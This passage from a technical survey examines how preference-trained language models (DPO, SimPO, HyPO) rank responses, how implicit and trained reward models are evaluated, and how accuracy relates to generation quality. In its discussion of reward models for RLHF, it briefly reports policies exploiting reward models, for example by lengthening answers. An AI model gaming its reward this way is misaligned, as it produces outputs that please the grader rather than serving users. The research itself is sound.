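For Zephyr, the results include the model before and after DPO. The figures are in percent.

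| Dataset | Averaged, before DPO | Averaged, after DPO | Summed, before DPO | Summed, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF (crowdworkers' choices between chatbot replies) | 49.5 | 50.9 | 46.2 | 46.5 |
| Stanford Human Preferences (Reddit votes) | 43.9 | 42.5 | 23.5 | 23.4 |
| AlpacaFarm (several human votes per pair) | 54.5 | 54.3 | 41.5 | 42.1 |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J (machine-written pairs) | 94.3 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 79.6 |

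DPO changed none of these figures by more than 1.4 points. The high scores on the last dataset are weak evidence about the effect of preference training, because GPT-2, which had none, reached 81.5% (averaged).

Ranking accuracy based on summed log-probabilities is 23%, much worse than guessing, probably because the preferred responses are usually longer. Dividing by length raises it to 42.5%, so the summed figure exaggerates how poorly the policy ranks the responses.

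Zephyr was trained on preferences from UltraFeedback, so low accuracy on these four datasets could mean that those preferences didn't transfer. Chen and colleagues also tested on UltraFeedback, but there they counted a prompt as correct only if the model ranked all four responses in the right order. Zephyr did so for 3.5% of prompts by average and 1.8% by sum, compared with 4.2% for a random order. These figures are not comparable with accuracies on pairs.

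Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on UltraFeedback pairs and tested it on other pairs from the same dataset. Its summed ranking accuracy was 55.9%, so the result is little better when the test data resembles the training data.

### How well an ideal policy would rank the pairs

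Even a perfectly trained DPO policy can leave some pairs in the wrong order, as the earlier example with β = 4 showed. To find out how many, Chen and colleagues calculated the ideal policy's ranking. Let α be the share of raters who prefer y_w. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between the two rewards is log(α / (1 − α)). Putting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π\*(y_w | x) / π\*(y_l | x) = [π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] × (α / (1 − α))^(1/β)

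The ideal ratio is the reference model's ratio multiplied by the raters' odds to the power 1/β. A small β makes the raters' opinion count for more.

Suppose 75% of raters prefer y_w, which gives odds of 3 to 1, but the reference model's ratio is e⁻¹⁰, so the dispreferred response is about 22,000 times as probable as the preferred one. With β = 0.1, the second factor is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, so the ideal policy reverses the reference model's ranking and makes the preferred response 2.7 times as probable as the other. With β = 0.5, the factor is only 3² = 9, and the dispreferred response remains about 2,400 times as probable. In this example, the ideal policy ranks the pair correctly only if β is below 0.11.

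The calculation needs the share of raters who preferred each response, which most datasets don't provide. Chen and colleagues therefore used AlpacaFarm, where four people judged each pair. They computed an idealised accuracy for five values of β from 0.01 to 10 and reported the minimum, median and maximum. For Zephyr-7B-DPO, the averaged ranking accuracy was 54%, compared with an idealised median of 98%. The summed ranking accuracy was 42%, compared with 99%. They call this difference the alignment gap, and the other three models had large gaps too.

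The true gap may be smaller. When all four raters agreed, Chen and colleagues set α to 0.999, which implies a reward difference of 6.9. But if 85% of people preferred a response, the reward difference would be only 1.7, and four raters chosen at random would still all prefer it 52% of the time.

The median for sums is also hard to reconcile with the formula. At β = 10, even a unanimous vote shifts the log of the ratio by at most 0.69. The lowest idealised accuracy for Zephyr's sums is 90%, but the model before DPO ranked only 41.5% of these pairs correctly. Both figures can be right only if the two summed log probabilities lie within 0.69 of each other in almost half the pairs, which is very unlikely for responses of more than a few tokens.

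The 98% for averages is not a ceiling for a model trained with ordinary DPO, because Chen and colleagues obtained it by putting length-normalised probabilities into the formula, while DPO's optimum depends on summed log-probabilities. There is probably still a gap, since with a β of 0.1 even a 75% majority would overturn a lead of nearly 11 in the reference model's summed log-probabilities. Following individual pairs through training is a more informative way to see whether DPO makes such corrections.

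### Why DPO rarely corrects a wrong ranking

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds each. They tracked whether the reference model and the current policy ranked the responses correctly in 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the reference model's wrong rankings when validation loss was lowest. The loss had been falling steadily, mostly because the reward gap grew on pairs already ranked correctly. Longer training corrected more rankings, but by then the model was overfitting.

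A theorem in the same work relates the ranking to DPO's loss. Let c be the reference model's lead for the wrong response:

c = log π_ref(y_l | x) − log π_ref(y_w | x)

The policy ranks a pair correctly exactly when the DPO loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). The loss depends on the policy's log-probability gap plus c, and it falls as the gap grows. The ranking changes when the gap is zero, where the loss is −log σ(βc).

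The table shows what this means for β = 0.1. The last column is the σ factor in DPO's gradient, which starts at 0.5.

| Reference model's lead for the wrong response | Loss at which the ranking changes | σ factor at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 43 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

A lead of 43 is not extreme, since the earlier pair with 300 and 200 tokens has one that large. By the time the order of such a pair changes, its σ factor in DPO's gradient is close to zero, so pairs with larger factors dominate the updates.

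The theorem explains why a low average loss can coexist with many wrong rankings, and it identifies the difficult pairs before training starts. It doesn't prove that DPO must fail, because the loss on a pair can still reach 0.013. Chen and colleagues looked at some of the difficult pairs and found that they were much longer than the easy ones. Easy pairs also tended to have a preferred response that was clearly better. Some of the rankings that DPO leaves unchanged may therefore have doubtful labels.

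The extension to identity preference optimisation (IPO) gives a stronger result. IPO uses the same log ratios as DPO but trains the difference between them towards a fixed target, 1/(2τ). If the target is 5 and the reference model favours the wrong response by 10 in log-probability, the loss is zero only when the policy still favours that response by 5, so training to zero loss guarantees the wrong ranking.

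Chen and colleagues suggest using a stronger reference model. Yuan and colleagues tested how far that could help by scoring UltraFeedback's training pairs with three versions of Llama-3-8B. Even the strongest, already trained with SimPO, gave the dispreferred response the higher summed log probability in about 45% of pairs. SimPO trains on average log probabilities, and some of these pairs will be wrong by the summed measure only because the preferred response is longer. But DPO measures change from the reference model's summed log probabilities, so it would still have many pairs to correct with such a model as its reference.

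Their own solution, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), changes one term in the loss. Write Δ_θ for the policy's log-probability gap between the preferred and dispreferred responses, and Δ_ref for the reference model's. DPO uses Δ_θ − Δ_ref, and HyPO uses

Δ_θ − max(0, Δ_ref)

HyPO is identical to DPO when the reference model ranks a pair correctly; otherwise it drops the reference model's term and trains on the policy's gap alone. If the reference model favors the rejected response by 10 in log-probability and β = 0.1, the σ factor starts at 0.73 instead of DPO's 0.5, and is still 0.5 when the policy's ranking becomes correct. In a run with otherwise identical settings, HyPO reached a summed ranking accuracy of 60.4%, compared with DPO's 55.9%, which still leaves about two in five pairs in the wrong order. Yuan and colleagues warn that when a label is wrong and the reference model is right, HyPO will learn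 the error more strongly than DPO would.

Franzone and colleagues report a much larger improvement from DPO itself. Their pairs are answers to legal questions, mostly about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each accompanied by retrieved passages. The preferred answer sticks more closely to the passages, or declines to answer if the passages don't contain the information. Ministral-8B started with an averaged ranking accuracy of 59.3% on held-out legal pairs, and DPO on a mixture of general and legal pairs raised it to 66.0%. When the researchers rewrote refusals and dispreferred answers in the legal training data to resemble the preferred ones in length and structure, accuracy rose to 84.9%.

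So DPO can correct many rankings if the pairs are suitable. Matching the lengths removes a large part of the reference model's lead in summed log-probability, and under the theorem that lead is what makes a pair difficult. The task is also narrower than general chat and has a consistent rule for which answer is better. However, some of the rewritten refusals follow templates, and the model may have learned to recognise their style. Franzone and colleagues did not test whether the trained model writes better legal answers.

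### Whether higher accuracy brings better responses

A model could rank existing responses perfectly and still generate bad ones. All four measures could count a pair as correct even if the policy, like the one in the earlier example, gives 88% of its probability to a third response that nobody judged.

Chen and colleagues compared summed ranking accuracy with win rate at successive points in one pass of DPO training. They trained Pythia-2.8B and had GPT-4 judge its responses to 500 of the training prompts against the reference model's. Both measures rose at first. After the policy's weights had moved some distance from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The loss on test data was still falling, so this was not overfitting in the usual sense.

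A further experiment scaled the reference model's term in DPO's loss by a factor between 0 and 2. A factor of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and 0 removes the reference model. With factors of 1.25 or more, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. With smaller factors, the weights moved further from their starting values during training, and models with higher ranking accuracy had lower win rates.

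Chen and colleagues suspect that widening the reward gap too far damages abilities the model acquired before preference training. Their experiments don't show that the gap is the cause, because distance from the starting weights also increases with the amount of training. They used a small model and a single dataset, and each win rate, measured on 500 prompts, has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

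Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied SimPO's target margin, γ, on Mistral-Base. As γ increased, reward accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, but the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 peaked and then fell.

A larger γ pushes the two averages further apart, which can correct the ranking of more pairs but can also lower the probability of both responses. Meng and colleagues observed that the average log probability of preferred responses fell as γ grew. They propose that there is a trade-off between learning the reward and keeping the model's probabilities realistic, and leave its study to future work.

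In both studies, a moderate amount of preference training improves both accuracy and the model's responses, but further training improves only accuracy. The studies use different methods, models and definitions of accuracy, which makes their agreement more convincing. The point at which responses stop improving differs between set-ups and can't be identified from accuracy alone.

Accuracy can also mislead when the test pairs cover the wrong comparisons. Gopalan and colleagues ran DPO on their three-response example with two sets of comparisons. The reference model gives all three responses the same probability, so DPO's reward accuracy equals summed ranking accuracy. The accuracies below follow from the published probabilities if every label is correct.

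| Training comparisons | Best response | Middle response | Worst response | Accuracy on those comparisons | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of middle against worst, 5 of each other kind | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 83% | 0.895 |
| 10 of each kind | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 67% | 1.17 |

The expected reward before training is 1. By that measure, the policy with 83% accuracy has become worse and the one with 67% has improved. On a balanced test set, the policy with 83% accuracy would score only 33%, because it ranks only the middle and worst responses correctly relative to each other. High accuracy is reassuring only if the test pairs include the choices that matter when the model generates text.

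Recent results with larger models are mixed. HyPO's results support a link between ranking accuracy and win rate. The HyPO version of Llama-3-8B had a higher summed ranking accuracy than the DPO version and won 55.9% of direct comparisons with it on AlpacaEval's prompts. (DPO's ranking accuracy is also 55.9%, by coincidence.) But HyPO could have improved the responses in some other way and raised accuracy as a side effect.

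*FocalPO* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. It cites Chen and colleagues' finding and gives more weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly, on which training makes more progress. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, FocalPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings, for example 25.8% against 22.6% on Mistral-Base. HyPO reached 32.8% there, but in those tests it also had a stronger reference model and an added margin.

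*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a case in which accuracy and win rate moved in opposite directions. It compares ordinary DPO with two variants designed for unreliable labels. RW-DPO reduces the weight of pairs whose labels look wrong, and PLC-DPO partly trains on the reversed label. When no labels were deliberately flipped, the two variants had win rates of 52.8% and 53.8% against DPO, but both had slightly lower preference accuracy. These differences are small, but a developer who chose among the three models by accuracy would pick DPO, which lost both direct comparisons.

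The gap is wider in image generation. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that automatic graders rated images from existing DPO-type methods highly, although the methods' implicit rewards distinguished preferred from dispreferred images hardly better than chance. A modified version of Diffusion-DPO raised the implicit reward's accuracy above 60% and the average win rate from about 69% to 79%. Accuracy and quality improved together here, but the original 69% win rate shows that training can improve a model's output considerably even when the implicit reward is almost useless for ranking.

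### When a reward model's accuracy predicts results

Researchers have studied the same question more thoroughly for separate reward models, whose accuracy is easier to vary while keeping the policy fixed. The answer depends on whether the developer uses the reward model for RLHF or for best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses from a language model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

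*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared both uses. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In most areas, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing would give 25% accuracy.

For best-of-N sampling, the researchers used Tulu 3 8B SFT to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. They used each of 113 reward models to select from the same responses, then scored the selections. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average result was 0.87. This is close to the best case for accuracy as a predictor, because best-of-N depends only on whether better responses score higher, which is what accuracy measures.

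For RLHF, Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same starting model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to give poorer results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all gave results similar to the DPO version's.

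This plateau held only when the reward model matched the policy well. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different model family, such as Llama Instruct for a Tulu policy, or was trained on a different kind of prompt. Some of the most accurate reward models hardly improved the policy, and changing the strength of the KL penalty did not remove the problem. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF, and recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

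Part of the explanation is that accuracy ignores the size of the difference between rewards. If one reward model scores three responses 0, 1 and 2 and another scores them 0, 0.001 and 0.002, both have perfect accuracy, but the second gives almost no signal for changing the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that scores the policy's own responses so similarly that training is extremely slow, while a much less accurate one can work faster. Rescaling the scores would fix the simple example, but not a reward model that gives very different scores to responses the policy never generates and nearly equal scores to those it does.

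Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some wrong rankings don't harm RLHF, and some even help. It proposes a measure that weights each mistake by how much it would harm a given policy. On Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, this measure usually predicts RLHF results better than plain accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.

The choice of benchmark also matters, because accuracy can apparently predict RLHF results well if the test is close enough to the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train the same multilingual policy. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while accuracy on CARE, which tests cultural awareness, explained over 60%.

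*R-Align* (2026) found only weak correlations, between 0.22 and 0.38, between accuracy and RLHF results for reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. On one of its three benchmarks, all the models scored between 73% and 76%, a range so narrow that a strong correlation would be hard to detect. But a stricter score on the same benchmark, which also checks the reasoning, had a correlation of 0.95 with RLHF results. Some of the correct verdicts apparently rested on bad reasons, which a policy in training could learn to exploit.

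*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes one such failure. The policy raised its reward largely by writing longer answers when trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. Benchmark accuracy was a reasonable guide to reward model quality overall, but higher accuracy did not reliably improve the Arena-Hard result, and vulnerability to this kind of exploitation mattered more.

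The results for best-of-N sampling apply most directly to DPO and SimPO when a developer uses an implicit reward to choose between finished responses. If the trained model writes the responses itself, its accuracy on the test pairs is a weaker guide, because its responses may be unlike any in those pairs.

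## Whether accuracy figures for different methods can be compared

Meng and colleagues compare the accuracy of SimPO and DPO on UltraFeedback in two ways, and both favour SimPO. First, they rank held-out pairs by each method's own final reward, which is the average log probability for SimPO and the log ratio for DPO. SimPO ranks more pairs correctly. Second, they take the training pairs that DPO's reward ranks correctly and rank them again by the DPO policy's average log probability. In almost half of these pairs, the dispreferred response has the higher average.

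The held-out comparison is evidence about the two methods because it could have favoured either one, whereas the comparison on training pairs could only have favoured SimPO.

### A test that SimPO cannot fail

The test on training pairs checks whether a method's reward and its policy's average log probability rank the two responses in the same order. SimPO's reward is the average log probability multiplied by a positive constant, so the rankings match on every pair for any model, even one with random weights or one trained on reversed labels. Meng and colleagues include the SimPO version of the test in an appendix and write that SimPO eliminates the discrepancy completely. That is correct, but it follows from the definition of SimPO's reward, not from what the model learned.

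We could just as easily design a test that DPO always passes. If we compared each method's reward with the log ratio between its policy and its starting model, DPO's reward would rank every pair the same way as the log ratio, but SimPO's would not.

The result shows that DPO's reward is a poor guide to its policy's average log probability. But it isn't enough to work out DPO's averaged ranking accuracy, because it leaves out the pairs that DPO's reward ranks incorrectly. Suppose DPO's reward is right on 80% of the training pairs, and the average log probability agrees on half of those. Both are then right on 40% of all pairs. The average could be right on all, some or none of the other 20%, so the averaged ranking accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

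We would also need the same figure for the starting model. An averaged ranking accuracy of 50% is an improvement if the model started at 40%, but a decline if it started at 55%. Even an ideal DPO policy can leave some pairs in the wrong order, as we explained in the previous section.

### What the held-out comparison measures

Comparing accuracy on held-out pairs is fair because each method is tested on labels it hasn't seen, using the reward it was designed to learn. The comparison supports the claim that SimPO's final reward agrees with UltraFeedback's labels more often than DPO's does. Meng and colleagues conclude more broadly that SimPO's reward design generalises better and leads to better responses, which the comparison doesn't establish.

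A difference in accuracy between SimPO and DPO may come from the starting model as well as from the design of the reward. What the starting model learned before this training counts towards SimPO's reward but not DPO's. If the starting model's average log probability already ranked 55% of the pairs correctly, SimPO would start at 55% accuracy, while DPO would have to gain all of its accuracy through training. On a dataset where the starting model ranks most pairs incorrectly, SimPO would start at a disadvantage.

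The target margin γ also affects the comparison. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO's held-out accuracy rises with γ, and they used γ = 1.6, the highest value they tried, for Mistral-Base, their default setting for this kind of analysis. Some of SimPO's lead may therefore come from the margin rather than the average log probability. Comparing SimPO at γ = 0 with DPO would show how much.

In their introduction, Meng and colleagues say SimPO produces a "more accurate likelihood ranking" of held-out responses. For DPO, however, the held-out comparison uses a ranking by log ratio, which is not a likelihood. Comparing likelihood rankings would require ranking the same held-out pairs by the DPO policy's probabilities.

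### Three ways to score the same two models

An evaluator can compare DPO and SimPO by scoring each model with its own reward, scoring both by the policy's probabilities alone, or scoring both by the log ratio to a common starting model. These protocols can lead to three different conclusions.

Suppose a DPO-trained policy and a SimPO-trained policy start from the same model, and we test both on four preference pairs. The two responses in each pair have the same length, so summed and average log probabilities rank them the same way. The table gives invented numbers for the preferred response's lead in summed log probability. A negative lead means the dispreferred response is more probable.

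| Pair | Starting model | After DPO | After SimPO | Change with DPO | Change with SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 7 | 4 | −3 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 | −2 | −3 |
| 3 | −12 | −5 | −4 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | −8 | −2 | 5 | 6 | 13 |

DPO's reward ranks a pair correctly when the change in the lead is positive, because that change equals the difference between the two responses' log ratios. SimPO's reward does so when the lead itself is positive.

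| Score | Question it answers | DPO accuracy | SimPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each method's own reward | How well does each reward predict the labels? | 75% | 75% |
| Policy's log probability | Which response does the trained policy make more probable? | 50% | 75% |
| Log ratio to the starting model | Which response gained more from training? | 75% | 50% |

DPO and SimPO are equally accurate when each is scored with its own implicit reward. SimPO is more accurate when both are scored by policy probability, and DPO is more accurate when both are scored by the log ratio to the reference model. All three results are valid, but they measure different things.

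Scoring each method by its own reward makes sense when a developer plans to use that reward, for example to choose between finished responses or to label new pairs. It also tests each model on what its loss trained it to do. But the accuracies have different baselines. SimPO's 75% includes the two pairs that the starting model already ranked correctly, while DPO's 75% comes entirely from changes during training. If one method scores higher, we can't tell whether the training, the starting model or the reward formula is responsible.

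Policy probability puts all models, including the starting model, on the same scale and doesn't require a reference. Chen and colleagues argue for it because it is closer to what users receive. But the evaluator still has to choose between the sum and the average. Averages favour SimPO and sums favour CPO, because each method trains directly on that quantity.

This advantage is fair if we want a policy that makes better responses more probable, because a method that trains for this should get credit for succeeding. It becomes unfair when we treat a low score as proof that DPO failed to learn the preferences. In the example, DPO moved pairs 3 and 4 a long way in the right direction, but neither pair counts as correct when we score by policy probability.

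The log ratio to the starting model isolates the effect of training, because it is zero for every method before training begins. An evaluator can compute it as easily for SimPO as for DPO, since the starting model is still available even though SimPO's loss doesn't use it.

However, this protocol penalises SimPO for not increasing leads that its loss does little to increase. SimPO's updates are weak on a pair whose preferred response already leads by much more than γ, whereas DPO's updates don't take an existing lead into account. Training on other pairs can then easily shrink the lead under SimPO. When that happens, the pair counts as a mistake under the log ratio, although the policy still ranks it correctly. This happens to SimPO on pairs 1 and 2.

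When responses differ in length, the evaluator also has to decide whether to divide each log ratio by the number of tokens in the response, as length-normalised DPO does.

Researchers have little reason to publish only one of these accuracies, since all of them can be calculated from each response's token count and its summed log probability under the starting model and each trained policy. Once those sums are available, filling in the whole table takes almost no extra computation.

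### Controls that every protocol needs

Whichever score the evaluator uses, both methods should start from the same model and train on the same pairs. Otherwise, a difference in accuracy may not come from the loss. The methods also need comparable tuning. Meng and colleagues searched four learning rates for each method, along with three values of β for DPO, and two values of β and six of γ for SimPO. That makes 12 possible combinations for DPO and 48 for SimPO. If they tried every combination, SimPO had four times as many chances to score well. The comparison also depends on whether a developer selects the final settings by accuracy or by win rate, since the settings that maximise one may not maximise the other.

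Response length and style can change the result of a comparison even when both models were trained with DPO. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *RM-Bench* with 1,327 prompts on chat, safety, mathematics and code. They collected a correct and an incorrect response to each prompt, mostly from GPT-4o, in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The correct response has the more elaborate style in their "easy" comparisons, while the incorrect response has it in the "hard" ones.

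The table shows the accuracy of two DPO-trained models in percent.

| Model | Easy | Same style | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 86.9 | 66.7 | 37.7 | 63.8 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

The averages for Tulu and SOLAR differ by only one point, but Tulu strongly favours elaborate responses and SOLAR slightly favours plain ones. Tulu would score much higher than SOLAR on a test set in which most preferred responses were long and heavily formatted, and SOLAR would score higher if most were short. Evaluations should therefore report accuracy separately for pairs whose preferred response is longer than the rejected one, shorter, or about the same length.

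The starting model's accuracy is also essential, but subtracting it from the final accuracy can hide changes that cancel out. A method that corrects 10% of pairs but gets wrong another 10% that were right has the same net gain as one that changes nothing. Counting the two kinds of change separately is more informative.

Finally, the evaluator should check whether the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. If Meng and colleagues' held-out set was the 2,000 test pairs in the common version of UltraFeedback, an accuracy of 70% would have a margin of error of about two points. But both methods rank the same pairs, so the uncertainty in the difference depends on how often their rankings disagree.

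Suppose two models are tested on the same 2,000 pairs, and one has an accuracy of 70% and the other 72%, a difference of 40 pairs. If the models disagree on 200 pairs, the better one is right on 120 of them and the other on 80, which would be unlikely by chance. If they disagree on 800, the split is 420 to 380, which could easily be chance. We can't tell which case we are in from the two accuracies alone.

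### Scoring DPO models without their reference

Evaluators sometimes score a DPO model by policy probability alone because its developers haven't said which reference model they used, or because running two models takes more memory or time. Lambert and colleagues tested this shortcut on RewardBench, their benchmark for reward models, by scoring 14 released models with and without a reference model. Without one, average accuracy fell for every model, by between 4.5 and 18.0 points.

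The table shows four of these models. The last four columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the reference is removed.

| Model | With reference | Without | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 78.8 | 62.9 | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO | 78.0 | 62.5 | −6.1 | −21.2 | −48.7 | +13.7 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 75.4 | 64.5 | −9.2 | −16.6 | −18.3 | +0.5 |
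| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 71.3 | 66.8 | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |

The shortcut also changes the models' ranking. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat ranks eleventh of the 14 with a reference model and first without one. So the choice of score matters even when every model uses the same training method.

Length bias is probably not the main cause of the fall. Lambert and colleagues define the score without a reference as the probability of the whole response, which corresponds to the summed log probability, although they mention that an evaluator could normalise it. A summed score tends to favour shorter responses, but they designed the benchmark so that the preferred response is usually about as long as the other or shorter, so this bias should, if anything, raise accuracy.

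A more likely explanation is that much of what DPO learns is visible only as a change from the starting model. The probability of a refusal, for example, depends heavily on its wording and on how the starting model usually writes. Subtracting the starting model's log probability removes most of these effects and leaves something closer to the preference that DPO learned. This would explain why safety accuracy falls so far.

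Reasoning is the exception, with accuracy rising in 11 of the 14 models. Most of the reasoning pairs compare correct code with buggy code, often differing by only one or two tokens. A competent starting model may already assign the bug a low probability, and subtracting that model's log probability would discard this useful information.

The increase of 35.8 points for Qwen in ordinary chat may have occurred because the evaluators used the wrong reference model. Lambert and colleagues name the Qwen chat models among those whose developers don't clearly document the reference model. All three Qwen chat models they tested improved in chat by at least 25 points without a reference, while the other 11 models got worse. In a separate experiment, they deliberately used a similar but incorrect reference model, and accuracy dropped to about the level of guessing. A DPO accuracy is therefore hard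 to interpret unless we know which reference model the evaluator used.

Liu and colleagues ran a more controlled version of this comparison. They used four DPO models from the Tulu 2.5 series, each trained on a different preference dataset, with Tulu-2-13B as the common reference model. They also tested ordinary reward models trained on the same datasets. The figures are average accuracies on RM-Bench, in percent.

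| Training data | DPO with reference | DPO without reference | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 62.1 | 54.4 | 60.1 |
| StackExchange | 59.9 | 53.6 | 56.9 |
| Nectar | 58.8 | 44.6 | 54.1 |
| Chatbot Arena | 57.5 | 47.8 | 52.2 |

Without the reference, accuracy falls from 57.5–62.1% to 44.6–54.4%. Length may well explain much of this fall. When the reference is missing, Liu and colleagues set its probability to 1, which leaves only the policy's summed log probability. The concise chat responses average 40 tokens and the detailed ones more than 350, so the sum will nearly always be higher for the concise response.

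Such a score would get almost every easy comparison wrong and almost every hard one right, whatever the content. If it ranked 60% of the same-style pairs correctly, its average accuracy would be (0 + 60 + 100) / 3, or 53%. We can therefore infer little from the results about how the average log probability would have done, and they aren't evidence against SimPO's reward.

These results don't contradict Chen and colleagues' case for judging the policy alone, because the two accuracies answer different questions. A developer who uses a DPO model to grade responses should keep the reference model, because the log ratio grades them more accurately. But the reference model isn't used in generation, so the developer should leave it out when measuring which of two responses the model is more likely to write.

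### DPO's reward against trained reward models

A separately trained reward model is a useful comparison for DPO because both use the same loss on the same kind of data. In these comparisons, each model uses its own reward.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with reward models that share as many of its settings as possible, including the learning rate, batch size, number of passes over the data and order of examples. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries, with four random seeds. The reward models ranked 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% of the validation pairs correctly, from the smallest model to the largest. DPO was less accurate at all three sizes.

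Huang and colleagues suggest three possible causes. Their reward model's loss applies only at the final token, while DPO's applies to every token. DPO's loss also includes β, which the reward model's loss doesn't. And adjusting a single output layer can substantially change a reward model's reward, but changing DPO's reward that much requires changing the probabilities of many tokens.

A comparison with identical settings can still be unfair. Huang and colleagues used one learning rate throughout their project and did not tune it for DPO, so a different rate might have narrowed the gap. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, chose settings for each method separately. They trained their reward models for one pass at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and their DPO models for two passes at 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.03. Although the settings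 differ, the methods are tuned more equally, which is usually the better way to find out what each can do.

In one study, two Gemma models and Mistral-7B were trained on UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena or HH-RLHF data, with three seeds. On test pairs from the same dataset as the training pairs, the explicit reward model and DPO's implicit reward were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of experiments. Across the five settings where the test data differed from the training data, DPO's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

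Lin and colleagues also tested two kinds of shift separately. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had Llama-3-8B models write new responses, which GPT-4 labelled. DPO's reward was less accurate than the reward model in both cases.

Lin and colleagues' results may also explain DPO's lower accuracy in Huang and colleagues' experiment. The training pairs there compare summaries from 47 combinations of sources, while the validation pairs cover 241, which means many validation pairs are unlike anything in training.

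A modest difference in accuracy can matter when the reward is used to label new data. Lin and colleagues took a DPO-trained Gemma-2B and trained it for two more rounds on its own responses, labeled with either DPO's reward or a separate reward model. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 11.1% with DPO's reward and to 13.9% with the separate reward model.

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that DPO has the harder task, because writing a good answer is generally harder than recognising one. It reports that DPO's objective needs a larger model to fit well. It also attributes the difficulty to the large vocabulary, since most tokens are rare and learning through their probabilities is inefficient. It proposes removing the log-softmax step from DPO's formula, so that the reward no longer uses normalised probabilities,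 and reports that this makes the implicit reward more effective. But DPO's derivation relies on those probabilities, so an improvement in the modified reward need not make the policy write better responses.

Liu and colleagues found the opposite of Huang and Lin. In the table above, DPO with its reference is more accurate than the trained reward model on all four datasets, by 2.0 to 5.3 points. RM-Bench's responses come mostly from GPT-4o and differ considerably from the training data, so DPO does not always generalise worse than a trained reward model. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference model helps. The smaller differences could be noise, since the chat section has only 129 prompts but counts for a quarter of the average, but chance is a less convincing explanation for DPO being ahead on all four datasets.

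*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) found a clear advantage for the reward model. The benchmark has 1,097 sets of four responses that differ in style, such as a terse legal definition and a chatty explanation for teenagers. Each response has its own prompts, written to make it the best of the four. A model that ignored the prompt and always ranked the four responses the same way would get exactly 50% of pairs right and choose the best response 25% of the time.

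Zhou and Li tested two released models built on the same version of Llama. The Tulu 3 reward model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly and chose the best of four responses 39.3% of the time. The Tulu 3 DPO model, which they scored by its summed log ratio, ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly and chose the best response 31.1% of the time. Zhou and Li did not train either model, so they could not control the data or the tuning, which may explain some of the gap.

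The evidence doesn't yet explain why results on RM-Bench and RMGAP conflict. One possible explanation is that DPO's reward is less sensitive to style, which would help on RM-Bench, where a good grader ignores style, and hurt on RMGAP, where the grader has to match the style to the prompt. But Tulu-2-DPO-13B's accuracy on RM-Bench falls from 86.9% to 37.7% when the incorrect response has the more elaborate style, so at least one DPO model is very sensitive to style.

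The disagreement also matters for SimPO's lead over DPO. Meng and colleagues tested both methods on held-out pairs from the same dataset as the training pairs. Lin and colleagues found no difference between DPO and ordinary reward models in that setting, but they found one as soon as the data changed. We therefore can't tell from a comparison on UltraFeedback alone which method's reward would be more accurate elsewhere.

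### Accuracy curves in training logs

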